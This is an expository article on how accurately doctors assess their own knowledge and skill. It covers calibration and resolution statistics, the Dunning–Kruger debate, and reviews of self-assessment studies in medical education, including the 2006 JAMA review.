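# Physicians' self-assessment and the shift to self-monitoring during practice

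## What doctors are asked to judge about themselves, and how accuracy is measured

Self-assessment in medicine is doctors' judgement of their own knowledge, skill and performance. Regulators expect it, and continuing education depends on it because doctors largely decide which gaps to fill. For several decades, researchers have compared these judgements with outside evidence, such as examination scores, and have mostly found weak agreement. A systematic review in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) confirmed this result in 2006. From about 2005, some medical educators argued that the studies had tested the wrong ability, and that safety depends more on whether a doctor notices trouble during a case. Evaluating that argument requires knowing what doctors judge when they assess themselves and what the usual statistics can detect.

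### Why the profession relies on self-assessment

Medicine is a self-regulating profession: it claims the right to set its own standards, and it leaves qualified doctors to work for long stretches without anyone checking each decision. Regehr (2021), in *The real problem of self-assessment*, concludes that such a profession needs self-assessment it can trust. The reason is that competent doctors are supposed to keep learning throughout their careers and to direct that learning themselves. According to Ward, Gruppen and Regehr (2002), in *Measuring Self-assessment*, they must first identify what they need to learn before they can set sensible goals. A mistake at that step affects everything after it. A doctor who does not see that her knowledge of blood thinners is out of date has no reason to take a course on them, and may well spend the time on a subject she already knows.

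In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residencies, the programmes in which new doctors train for a specialty. Under its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), residents must show that they can identify the limits of their knowledge and expertise, set goals for improvement, and find and carry out suitable learning activities. A note in the section on professionalism adds that a patient is sometimes better off with another doctor whose skills or knowledge suit the case.

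The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, places similar duties on those already in practice. Its *Good medical practice* requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, consult colleagues where appropriate, and refer a patient elsewhere when this serves the patient's needs. Doctors must also take part in regular reviews and audits of their work, so they are not expected to rely on introspection alone.

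These duties involve two different activities. A doctor chooses courses at a desk, perhaps once or twice a year, but makes referral decisions in the consulting room many times a week. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) count both as uses of self-assessment in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*. They also borrow a distinction from cognitive psychology between monitoring, which is judging the state of one's own knowledge, and control, which is acting on that judgement by treating the patient, looking something up or sending the patient to a specialist. The distinction matters because a doctor may fail to notice that she is unsure, or may notice and carry on regardless. If doubt about an answer leads her to put it off, look something up or pass the case on, that is a deferral.

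### Three questions of different scope

Doctors may be asked to judge how good they are overall, how much they know about a topic such as hypertension, or whether they can handle the patient they are seeing now. They make the last judgement while they can still do something if the answer is no. A doctor can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, a cardiologist may correctly believe that she is a good doctor and knows hypertension well, yet not realise that her breathless patient has a lung disease she has hardly ever seen.

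Global self-assessment is a person's overall judgement of their ability or total performance in a domain. Some papers call it "summative self-assessment", and *Self-monitoring accuracy does not increase throughout undergraduate medical education* (Kämmer, Hautz and März, 2020) describes it as general and free of context. Rating oneself as a doctor is a global self-assessment, and so is guessing one's total mark on an examination. The hypertension question is also a global self-assessment when a doctor answers it away from any patient, because she still has to judge her overall ability across many possible cases, though in a smaller domain.

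Self-monitoring is noticing, while working on a specific problem, whether one has the knowledge or skill to deal with it. Kämmer and her co-authors give the example of a junior doctor in an emergency room who has to diagnose a patient with breathing difficulties. The doctor also has to judge whether the available information and her own abilities are enough to treat the patient well. If they are not, she should, for instance, slow down or consult a colleague.

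Papers define "self-monitoring" differently, which can mislead readers who move between them. Fraundorf and his co-authors use it for judgments about a topic, as in the hypertension question, and treat judgments about a single item as a finer level. *Self-monitoring in clinical practice* (2008) defines it much more broadly, to include curiosity about the effects of one's actions, willingness to change, and noticing one's emotional reactions. In *Self-monitoring and its relationship to medical knowledge*, McConnell, Regehr and colleagues (2012) use the term narrowly, for monitoring one problem at a time. This sense is the easiest to test, because a single answer is usually right or wrong.

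In both kinds of judgement, doctors assess their knowledge indirectly. Fraundorf and colleagues explain that people infer the strength of their knowledge from cues, which can be any signs that seem to go with knowing, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. Quick answers are often right, but a wrong diagnosis can also come to mind quickly and may then feel just as certain.

### What counts as accurate

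Checking whether a self-judgement is accurate requires an external measure. This is a standard that does not come from the person being assessed, such as an examination score, an observed performance, an audit of patient charts or ratings by other people. Doctors often have no such measure in ordinary work. After a wrong diagnosis, the patient may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die, and the doctor may never learn of the error. Researchers can supply an external measure, but not always a good one. If two expert raters disagree about the same performance, a doctor's self-rating cannot agree closely with both.

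Even with such a standard, accuracy can mean two things. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A doctor who thinks that 10% of her initial diagnoses are wrong is well calibrated if about 10% of them are wrong. Researchers can also check calibration with item-level confidence, which is a confidence judgement about one question, case or answer. A doctor should be right on about 80% of the cases where she puts her confidence at 80%. If she is right on only 60% of them, she is overconfident. This check needs a numerical scale, since no particular rate of success corresponds to "somewhat confident".

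Resolution is the degree to which a person is more confident on the items they get right than on those they get wrong. It does not depend on their overall level of confidence. Suppose a doctor answers half of a set of cases correctly, and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 70% in every wrong one. Her calibration is poor, because her confidence averages 80% but her success rate is 50%. Her resolution is perfect in the sense that she rates every wrong answer lower than every right one, so anyone who knew this pattern could use her ratings to find her mistakes.

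Calibration matters when doctors judge whether they know enough to treat their patients or need more training, and resolution matters when they decide which patient to reassess and which topic to study next. Fraundorf and his co-authors think doctors probably need both, and they suspect that some of the disagreement in medical education comes from authors who did not distinguish between the two.

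### The two statistics in the literature

Most of the older studies compared people with one another. Each participant supplies a self-rating, *x*, and receives a score on an external measure, *y*. The researcher then computes one correlation for the whole group:

*r* = Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)(*y* − mean of *y*) / √[Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)² × Σ(*y* − mean of *y*)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is high when people who rate themselves above the group's average also score above average, and near zero when self-ratings are unrelated to scores. This measures between-person accuracy, which depends on each person's position in the group. Ward and colleagues point out that it assumes everyone uses the rating scale in the same way.

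Correlation does not measure calibration, although readers sometimes assume it does. If four doctors score 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 and estimate their scores as 7, 8, 9 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every doctor has overestimated by two points. Subtracting each score from its estimate reveals the error. Averaging those differences can hide errors, because one doctor's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate and bring the group mean close to zero.

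The other statistic compares a person's answers with one another. For each participant the researcher takes the average confidence on right answers and the average confidence on wrong answers, and finds the difference:

*D* = mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong

A positive *D* means that the person was more confident, on average, when right, and a *D* of zero means that average confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. This within-person accuracy is a measure of resolution. Kämmer and colleagues scored "I am guessing" as 0, "I am fairly sure" as 0.66 and "I am very sure" as 1, and then compared the averages. Behaviour can also replace a confidence rating. McConnell and colleagues compared right and wrong answers by how long candidates spent on the question, whether they marked it for another look, and whether they changed their first response. The expected direction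 reverses with these indicators, because a person who senses a problem should spend more time on the question.

Because *D* compares each doctor only with themselves, a doctor who is cautious about everything can have the same *D* as one who is bold about everything. But the method needs some variation in a doctor's answers and ratings. *D* can't be calculated for a doctor who makes no errors, and it is zero for one who gives every answer the same rating, whatever the reason.

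### A worked example

In this invented example, four doctors each diagnose 10 cases. As they work, they flag any case where they doubt their answer. At the end, each estimates how many of the 10 they got right.

| Doctor | Correct | Own estimate | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.60 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.58 |
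| C | 7 | 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 0.52 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.88 |
| All | 26 | 26 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 26 | |

Take the estimates first. Both the scores and the estimates average 6.5. Doctor A's estimate is 0.5 above the average and her score 1.5 below it, which contributes −0.75 to the top line of the correlation. Doctors B, C and D contribute 0.25, −0.25 and 0.75. The sum is zero, and so is the correlation. The weakest and the strongest doctor gave the same estimate, and nobody could use these self-ratings to decide who needs more training. (The group's average estimate is exactly right, which is the cancelling of errors at work.)

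The flags give a very different impression. Together the doctors flagged 11 of their 14 errors (79%) but only 4 of their 26 correct answers (15%). If a flagged answer counts as confidence 0 and an unflagged answer as confidence 1, each doctor's *D* is the share of errors flagged minus the share of correct answers flagged. The four values average about 0.65. Both shares are needed because a doctor who flagged all ten cases would catch every error, but her flags would not separate her errors from her correct answers.

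In a clinic, those flags could help doctors prevent many errors. If the doctors looked up every flagged case and always found the correct diagnosis, the number of errors would fall from 14 to 3. This would take 15 searches, 4 of them unnecessary. It is generous to assume that every search would succeed, but the zero correlation does not show that such a gain is possible.

The two statistics also do not have to move together. If Doctor A had estimated 5 instead of 7, the correlation would have risen from zero to about 0.95, while every flag stayed the same. A correlation from four people is very unstable, and real studies use larger groups, but the two measures can vary independently in a group of any size. Doctor A's own flags and estimate did not match. She flagged 5 of her 10 cases, then estimated that she had got 7 right. If she had counted the cases she did not flag, she would have estimated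 5, her actual score.

In the reverse case, also invented, Doctor E predicts that she will get 7 out of 10 and does, but she has no idea which three answers are wrong and gives each one a confidence of 70%. Her calibration is perfect and her *D* is zero. If she has time to look up three cases, she can only pick them at random, and on average she will find 0.9 of her three errors. If her rule is to look up anything below 80%, she will look up all ten cases, and with a threshold of 60% she will look up none. A group of doctors like her, with different scores and equally exact predictions, would produce a correlation of 1 between self-ratings and scores. Their self-assessments could be used to decide which doctors need further training, but not which of today's patients need a second opinion.

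Within-person accuracy is not the only kind worth having. Ward and her co-authors favoured within-person measures for many purposes, but still held that recognising one's overall competence or incompetence is key to safe practice. A doctor who gets 2 cases out of 10 right, and flags exactly the 8 she gets wrong, has a *D* of 1, the highest possible value. She should not be seeing those patients without supervision, but *D* alone would not distinguish her from a colleague who makes a single error and flags only that case.

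## Early findings and the dispute over measurement, 1980s to 2005

*Student self-assessment in higher education* (Falchikov and Boud, 1989) pooled dozens of studies in which students and teachers marked the same work. The students came from medicine, law, engineering, psychology, dietetics and other subjects. According to a later summary by Ward and colleagues, 44 studies gave correlations between the two sets of marks from −0.05 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.39. At that average, students' own marks account for about 15% of the variation in their teachers' marks (0.39² ≈ 0.15). Students who placed themselves near the top of the class were somewhat more likely than others to belong there, but the relationship was too weak to identify the best students from their own marks.

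The wide range may partly reflect differences among students, since Falchikov and Boud found closer agreement in advanced courses than in introductory ones, and in science than in other subjects. They also found closer agreement in well-designed studies than in poorly designed ones, which suggests that weak research had made some students look worse at judging themselves than they were. The average has held up fairly well. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* pooled 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found an average of 0.466. That result also varied with the criteria people used to judge themselves and the reliability of the questionnaire.

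In 1991, Gordon reviewed 18 studies from the health professions. According to Ward and her co-authors, the correlations for factual knowledge ranged from 0.02 to 0.65. Six studies asked for a global self-assessment of performance over a longer period, and none found a correlation above 0.32. Gordon attributed these results to trainees mostly reporting a general view of themselves, which outside feedback hardly changed.

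Ehrlinger and Dunning showed in 2003 that people's general view of their ability can influence how they judge a particular performance. They gave all participants the same test but told some that it measured abstract reasoning, at which people rated themselves highly, and others that it measured computer programming, at which they rated themselves poorly. The two groups scored about the same, yet the people who thought they had taken a reasoning test gave higher estimates of their scores.

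### The weakest performers and the "double curse"

A correlation for a whole group does not show who is making the errors. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that the least competent people make the largest ones. They tested Cornell University students on humor, logic and grammar. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. In the next two, 45 students took a 20-question logic test and 84 took a 20-question grammar test. The students then estimated their percentile, or rank among their peers, where 50 is average. After the logic and grammar tests, they also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

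The quarter of students with the lowest scores on the humour test stood at the 12th percentile on average and placed themselves at the 58th. Kruger and Dunning found much the same on the other two tests:

| Test | Group | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Bottom quarter | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Logic | Top quarter | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
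| Grammar | Bottom quarter | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Grammar | Top quarter | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

This is the unskilled-and-unaware pattern, also called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Kruger and Dunning attributed it to a "dual burden", which Dunning and his colleagues later called the "double curse". In many domains, people need the same knowledge to produce a right answer and to recognise one. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and see nothing wrong on rereading the sentence. Since people usually choose the answer that seems most reasonable to them, those who cannot spot their mistakes will assume they have done well. On this account, failures of self-monitoring on single questions add up to an inflated global self-assessment. If the same holds for doctors, those who most need further training are the least likely to seek it.

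### The statistical objection

The pattern can also appear when weak and strong performers have exactly the same insight. Suppose that nobody taking a test knows how they compare with the others, and everyone guesses the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter has an average percentile of 12.5, so it overestimates itself by an average of 47.5 points. The top quarter averages 87.5 and underestimates itself by 27.5 points. A graph of these results would look much like the published ones. The guesses of students in the actual logic study were nearly as uniform, with the weakest quarter guessing the 62nd percentile and the strongest the 68th. An analysis in Fortune (2023) similarly argues that asking people to compare themselves with others greatly exaggerates how much the weakest performers overestimate themselves.

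The example can be made more general. Let *m* be the group's average guess, and let *b* be the number of points by which guesses rise for each point of actual percentile. If guesses rise in a straight line, the average errors are:

bottom quarter: (*m* − 50) + 37.5 × (1 − *b*)

top quarter: (*m* − 50) − 37.5 × (1 − *b*)

The first term is shared optimism, and the second is regression to the mean. When guesses follow scores imperfectly, people with extreme scores make less extreme guesses on average. Ward and colleagues note that a random number generator would produce the same overestimation at the bottom and underestimation at the top. They add that medical educators had reported this pattern in 1985 and 1993, and that some writers had attributed it to motives such as protecting the ego.

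Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection. They accepted that regression virtually guarantees some overestimation among the lowest scorers, but argued that regression alone would make the errors at the top equally large, when in fact they were smaller. This reply is weak, because optimism shared by all participants would increase the errors at the bottom and reduce those at the top. Their participants were optimistic, placing themselves on average at the 61st percentile on the logic test, when the true average is the 50th by definition.

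Estimates of the number of correct answers involve no comparison with other people, so part of the objection does not apply to them, but they do not clearly point to a special defect in weak students. On average, the whole grammar group answered 13.3 questions correctly and estimated 15.2. A straight line through the results of the bottom and top quarters passes almost exactly through that overall average. If the weakest students were especially poor at judging their own performance, one might expect the estimates to curve upwards at the low end.

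Kruger and Dunning had better evidence from two experiments that do not depend on the gap between students' estimated and actual scores. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, they brought back the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters and asked each to grade five tests by other students. The grades correlated with the actual scores at 0.66 on average for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. The students then looked at their own tests again. The strong students raised their percentile estimates, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else found the questions as easy as they did. The weak students did not lower their estimates, even though they had just seen better work than their own.

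In the last experiment, 140 students attempted ten logic problems, each requiring them to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. After the students had estimated their results, the researchers gave half of them a short lesson in solving such problems and the rest an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. The weak students who had the lesson judged themselves much more accurately than before. They also lowered their opinion of their general reasoning ability, which the lesson had if anything improved. Regression cannot explain the change, because their test scores were the same before and after the lesson. The experiment is good evidence that people need some knowledge to see their mistakes, but it does not establish that lack of knowledge accounts for the whole 50-point gap on the earlier tests.

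In 2002, Krueger and Mueller pointed out that an unreliable test puts some able people in the bottom quarter through bad luck, making their reasonable guesses look inflated. Kruger and Dunning answered that the pattern barely changed when they estimated and corrected for measurement error. In further work with colleagues, they found that it also persisted when participants were promised up to $100 for accurate estimates, so carelessness is an unlikely cause.

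More recent tests have produced mixed results. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski studied 929 people who had taken an intelligence test. They looked for a bend in the line relating self-estimates to scores and a wider scatter of estimates among low scorers, neither of which regression produces, and found little sign of either. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies with much larger samples in 2021 and concluded that weak performers really are worse at judging whether an answer is right. The two results are compatible if regression and optimism produce most of the gap between self-estimates and scores, and a smaller difference in noticing errors produces the rest. Medical writers have not abandoned the effect, and Fraundorf and colleagues still describe the poorest performers in a domain as the least accurate judges of themselves.

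The dispute is about why weak performers overestimate themselves. In the invented example, the weakest performers do believe they are above average, and a regulator would have reason to worry about them. But the explanation affects the remedy. If nobody knows where they stand, every doctor needs outside information about their performance. If the weakest doctors have particular difficulty recognising errors, they may also need teaching before they can use that information.

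### The pattern in new doctors

Hodges, Regehr and Martin (2001), in *Difficulties in Recognizing One's Own Incompetence*, looked for the pattern in medicine by reanalysing an earlier experiment. Family practice residents had interviewed a standardised patient, an actor trained to play a patient, and rated their own performance. They then watched and rated four videotaped interviews of varying quality based on the same scenario, and could then change their self-ratings. The researchers divided the residents into thirds according to experts' ratings and compared how each third responded to the videos.

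The top third became more accurate after seeing the videos. Some residents in the bottom third did too, but less consistently, and two of the eight raised self-ratings that were already too high. Eight people are too few to show how common this is among new doctors, but a change after the videos is more informative than the initial gap between self-rating and score, which regression to the mean alone could produce. Sawdon, in *The impact of feedback and personality type*, found such a gap when 193 medical students predicted their examination grades. Students who failed predicted too high, those who passed were accurate, and those who earned a merit predicted too low. Sawdon calls this a case of "incompetent and unaware", but the same pattern could appear even if all the students had equal insight into their performance.

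In the residents' raw self-ratings, Hodges and colleagues could not see the problem at all, because the residents used the rating scale in different ways. The difference between strong and weak residents appeared only after the researchers had expressed each self-rating relative to that resident's ratings of the four videos:

*z* = (self-rating − mean rating of the videos) / standard deviation of the video ratings

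A resident who rates herself 5 out of 7 is claiming to be much better than the people she watched on video if she rated them around 3, but worse if she rated them around 6. Her raw self-rating is 5 in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

### The case against the correlations

In 2002, Ward and her co-authors included this difficulty in a wider criticism of the research. They reviewed 67 studies of self-assessment in higher education and the health professions. In 55 of them, researchers relied at least partly on a correlation across the group or on the percentage of self-ratings that matched an expert's. When either figure was low, the researchers usually concluded that the participants could not judge themselves.

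That conclusion assumes that the expert is right. Few researchers had checked whether two experts would agree, and their results varied widely. Supervisors who saw orthopaedic residents in different settings and rated them from memory at the end of a rotation had a reliability of only 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Two communication experts who watched the same videotaped interviews reached 0.94. An unreliable standard limits how high any correlation can go. In the usual statistical model, the maximum is the square root of the standard's reliability, so even residents who knew their own performance perfectly would reach only about 0.52 against the orthopaedic supervisors (√0.27 ≈ 0.52). A correlation of 0.39 looks quite respectable when the maximum is 0.52 rather than 1.

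Experts may agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. In a study of surgical trainees, supervisors' ratings of cognitive achievement correlated at 0.55 with the trainees' scores on a national examination, which leaves about 70% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Other researchers had found that supervisors gave most weight to knowledge, while medical students gave more weight to other abilities. A student who is good with patients but knows too little pharmacology would therefore rate herself higher than her supervisor does, even if both judge her abilities correctly.

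Even when raters have the same ability in mind, they may use the rating scale differently. Ward and colleagues imagine an expert who gives four students 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 7, while each student gives herself 5. Because the self-ratings do not vary, they show no relation to the expert's. But when the students also rate one another, all four rank the group correctly. The best student gives the others 4, 3 and 2, and the worst gives them 6.5, 6 and 5.5, which puts her own 5 last. A researcher using the usual analysis would compare only the self-ratings with the expert's and wrongly conclude that none of the students knows where she stands.

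A single correlation also hides differences between individuals. In another invented example from the same paper, 100 of 120 people judge themselves perfectly. Ten of the others are above average but grossly underestimate themselves, and ten are below average and overestimate themselves. The correlation for the whole group is still only 0.236. A researcher with only that figure would call the group poor at self-assessment and could not tell which 20 people needed help.

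Errors in self-ratings cancel out in an average, so some uses of self-ratings are more defensible than others. *Evidence for the Validity of Grouped Self-Assessments* argues from four data sets that a group's average self-rating can measure the group's performance well, even where self-ratings predict individual achievement badly. A medical school might therefore learn something about a course from its students' average self-ratings, but much less from individual ratings about which students should repeat it.

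Some of these problems have practical solutions. Researchers can average several experts' ratings, or divide the observed correlation by the square root of the experts' reliability. They can show everyone the same examples of good and bad work, or let students help define what they will judge. In a 1985 study, medical students wrote their own criteria at the start of a family medicine placement, and their self-ratings at the end correlated 0.74 with the teachers' ratings.

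Studies with clear tasks and shared criteria have continued to report good agreement. Parra León, Pantoja Vallejo and Nelson, in *Variability In The Accuracy Of Self-Assessments*, found that university students' assessments correlated strongly overall with their instructor's when both used the same criteria, rubric and scale. *Bridging the gap* reports correlations of 0.83 before and 0.81 after practical training in obstetrics and gynaecology for final-year medical students. These results refute any general claim that students can't assess themselves. They are weaker evidence about practising doctors, who seldom have a rubric for their own competence.

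### Ranking one's own skills

Even with better experts and clearer scales, participants must still guess a mark that somebody else will give. In 2005, Colliver and colleagues called such study designs "guess your grade". To guess well, a student has to know how hard the test is, how strict the examiner will be and perhaps how well her classmates have prepared. She may know exactly which parts of a chest examination she performs badly and still guess the wrong grade.

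Ward and her co-authors recommended, as a possible remedy, a different method that Regehr and colleagues had proposed in 1996. Students interviewed a standardised patient in a psychiatric setting, then ranked ten communication skills by placing one in each of ten boxes, from the skill that needed most work to the one that needed least. An expert who had watched the interview filled in the same form, and the researchers correlated the two rankings separately for each student.

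For two complete rankings of ten skills, the correlation is:

*r* = 1 − (sum of *d*²) / 165

Here *d* is the difference between the student's and the expert's rank for a skill. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones average zero. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. If a student agrees with the expert about eight of ten skills but swaps the best with the worst, the sum of squares is 162 and the correlation falls to 0.02. Such a low score is reasonable if the ranking is used to plan what to learn, because she would spend her time on the skill that needs it least.

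The method removes the problem of scale, since everyone must use each of the ten boxes once. It also gives a separate result for each student. The average correlation was 0.43, or 0.58 after correction for disagreement among the experts. This is somewhat higher than the 0.39 that Falchikov and Boud found, but the figures measure different things and do not show that one group judged itself better than the other.

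Relative ranking forces a student with ten equally good skills to invent differences between them, and, like *D*, it provides no information about her overall level. It also takes place after the interview, too late for a doctor who noticed a problem to do anything about it for that patient. *An educational approach for early student self-assessment in clinical periodontology* illustrates what the individual approach can add in training. Dental students and staff scored the same explicitly defined clinical work over three sessions. The students' average scores did not differ significantly from the staff's, but the correlations within individual students were only medium overall, so group averages alone would have given too favourable a picture.

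### A test where the standard was clear

If poor measurement explained most of the weak results, people should judge themselves much better in a domain with clear answers and regular feedback. Eva and colleagues examined this in *How Can I Know What I Don't Know?* (2004) with medical students at McMaster University in Canada, who took the Personal Progress Inventory, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge. The students had already received a lot of feedback from this form of testing, so they had good reason to know roughly how they would do.

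The students could not predict what percentage of questions they would answer correctly. A student's previous score predicted the next one much better than the student's own expectation did. The students did know that third-year students typically outperform first-year students, and they judged their results relatively accurately after taking the test.

Much of the 2002 critique does not apply to this study. A multiple-choice test has a fixed key, so disagreement between expert raters cannot explain the students' poor predictions. The percentage of correct answers means the same to everyone, which largely removes the problem with rating scales. Past scores predicted new ones well by comparison, so the results were also stable enough to be predictable. Students would probably have made better predictions by repeating their last score than by judging their own knowledge.

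Other objections remain. Comparing predictors across a group does not show whether some students forecast their scores well, a multiple-choice test covers only part of what a doctor does, and the students still had to guess a grade. Eva and his co-authors had improved the conditions for guessing, but the guesses made beforehand were still poor. Students who had just worked through the questions, and could draw on how the answering had gone, made better estimates. A doctor choosing next year's courses has to judge her knowledge without that experience, whereas a doctor seeing a patient gains it as she works.

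## The 2006 JAMA review and the syntheses that followed

Most of the early evidence on self-assessment came from students. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) examined whether qualified doctors judge themselves accurately. Two American requirements relied on their ability to do so. Most state medical boards required doctors to earn continuing education credits, and the American Board of Medical Specialties had made self-assessment part of keeping a specialty certificate.

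The researchers looked for studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an external measure. At least half of a study's participants had to be practising doctors, residents or similar professionals, such as nurse practitioners. Participants had to work in the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, Australia or New Zealand, where training and continuing education are similar. Studies of medical students did not qualify.

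Davis and his co-authors screened 725 articles, read 30 in full and kept 17, published between 1988 and 2005. Three of these used two external measures each, which gave 20 comparisons. Self-ratings had little, no or an inverse relationship with the external measure in 13 comparisons and a positive relationship in the other seven. The researchers did not combine the results in a meta-analysis because the studies covered different abilities and measured them in different ways. They called the evidence "suboptimal in quality" but concluded that most of it suggested physicians have a limited ability to assess themselves accurately.

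They also distinguished three types of self-assessment. Predictive self-assessment is a forecast of one's performance on a coming test. Summative self-assessment looks back, either at a performance just finished or at one's ability over a longer period. Concurrent self-assessment means identifying what one currently needs to learn. Sorting the 20 comparisons by type gives this split:

| Type | Studies | Little, no or inverse relationship | Positive relationship |
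|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Summative | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Concurrent | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The summative studies look best, but with so few comparisons in each row the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Five studies with different answers

Studies by Leopold, Tracey, Parker, Woods and Fernandez, each working with colleagues, show how far the results diverged.

| Study | Participants | Self-rating | External measure | Result |
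|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold, 2005 | 93 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Confidence in injecting a knee | Performance on a simulated knee | *r* = −0.25 |
| Tracey, 1997 | 67 general practitioners | Knowledge of medical topics | True–false tests | *r* = 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Parker, 2004 | 311 family medicine residents | Expected examination score | Actual score | *r* below 0.3 |
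| Woods, 2004 | 178 primary care and emergency physicians | Comfort with diagnosing smallpox | Written cases and photographs | Odds ratio 2.2 |
| Fernandez, 2004 | 48 family physicians and internists | Language skills and cultural competence | Patients' ratings of their care | Odds ratio 5.25 |

In Leopold's study, more confident participants gave slightly worse injections on average. After a course, participants' confidence matched their skill somewhat better, but overconfidence persisted. Older and more experienced participants judged their own skill no more accurately than the rest.

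In Tracey's study, general practitioners in New Zealand rated their knowledge of 20 topics and then took tests on thyroid disease, diabetes and sexually transmitted disease. Some who had reported knowing little about a subject did well on its test, while some who had reported little or no need to learn about it did badly. In Parker's study, residents from 13 training programmes predicted their scores on an in-training examination. The lowest-scoring quarter predicted poorly, although regression to the mean would produce some of that error.

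The other two results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half of the doctors who feel uncomfortable diagnosing smallpox get a high score, their odds are 1. With an odds ratio of 2.2, the odds for the more comfortable doctors would be 2.2, so about 69% of them would get a high score. An odds ratio of 5.25 would raise the figure to 84%.

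Fernandez's result is therefore the most favourable of the five, but it is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.59 to 17.27, or from 61% to 95% in the same illustration, and Davis and colleagues found the calculation unclear. *Patient-Reported Quality of Communication Skills in the Clinical Workplace* (Ortega, Avila and Park, 2022) gives the result some support, using patients' ratings from 214 encounters with clinicians who were learning medical Spanish. Both the patients and the 18 clinicians who rated themselves gave lower scores for encounters in Spanish than for those in English. As a group, the clinicians knew which language they were weaker in, but that is easier than knowing whether one's Spanish is good enough for a particular consultation.

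### What a count of results can support

When reviewers count positive and negative results, the total depends heavily on how many people took part in each study. Davis and his co-authors put Woods's smallpox study among the seven positive results and Tracey's study among the 13 others, yet the two may have found relationships of about the same strength. A standard approximation turns an odds ratio (OR) into a correlation:

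*d* = ln(OR) × √3 / π

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

For Woods's odds ratio of 2.2, this approximation gives a correlation of 0.21, the same as Tracey's highest. The figure is rough because the approximation assumes that the odds ratio compares two groups of equal size. Woods had 178 participants, whereas Tracey had 67, too few for a correlation below about 0.24 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

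Most of the studies were smaller still, with a median of 50 participants. At that size, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.22, only about a third of such studies would find a significant positive relationship, which is close to the observed 7 of 20. The match is partly luck, since not all the comparisons were correlations, but a count of 13 to 7 is compatible with a weak positive relationship in most of the studies.

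The majority disappears if participants are counted instead of comparisons. The ten studies with only unfavourable results had 731 participants, and the five with only favourable results had 736. The remaining two, with 34 participants between them, had one result of each kind. But counting participants is no better a way to weigh the evidence, because more than half of those on the favourable side came from a single survey of 414 specialists. In that survey, by Paradise and colleagues, doctors who considered themselves skilled at recognising sexual abuse in children agreed with an expert panel more often than other doctors did. Still, up to 20% of the self-described experts disagreed with the panel, and only 38% of the doctors approached took part.

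One of the seven positive results is doubtful. Robbins and colleagues asked 55 doctors in Canada how sensitive they were to patients' hidden emotions, then checked their diagnoses of depression and anxiety against patients' test scores and charts. Davis and his co-authors counted the result as positive because self-rated sensitivity correlated with diagnosing these problems. They also report that the doctors who rated themselves higher were less accurate. Both findings could be true if those doctors made the diagnosis more often, both correctly and incorrectly. A reviewer interested in accuracy would not have counted this study as positive, and the count would have been 14 to 6.

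Some of the unfavourable results concern overestimation, which a correlation does not measure. Barnsley and colleagues found that 30 new doctors in Australia performed worse on seven practical skills than their confidence ratings suggested. But the doctors rated their confidence on a four-point scale, which is a poor basis for checking calibration. Young and colleagues had a better design. They asked 50 Australian general practitioners to explain terms from evidence-based medicine to an interviewer who did not know how the doctors had rated their own understanding. The explanations rarely matched the level the doctors had claimed and never exceeded it. This is good evidence of overestimation, but the more confident doctors may still have understood more than the others.

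The weakest doctors may also be missing from some samples. Claridge and colleagues studied surgeons' teaching and found that residents gave higher ratings to the surgeons who agreed to assess themselves than to those who did not. If poor performers overestimate themselves most, studies of volunteers will overstate how accurately doctors assess themselves.

Bajaj (2007), in *Outside the (Pill)box*, objected to the external measures, arguing that doctors develop strategies for examinations with actors that they would never use in practice, and that only one of the 17 studies looked at clinical outcomes. The objection is fair, because a doctor who misjudges her score in a role-play may judge her ordinary work quite well. But the studies with real patients do not consistently support doctors' self-assessments. Patients in Fernandez's study tended to agree with how their doctors rated themselves,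 while evidence from the charts in Robbins's study counted against the doctors who thought themselves most perceptive.

### Learning needs are not doubts about a case

Neither of the two studies in the "concurrent self-assessment" category questioned doctors while they were treating patients, although the name suggests that they did. The doctors in Tracey's study rated their knowledge of whole topics on a questionnaire, which is a global self-assessment in a small domain.

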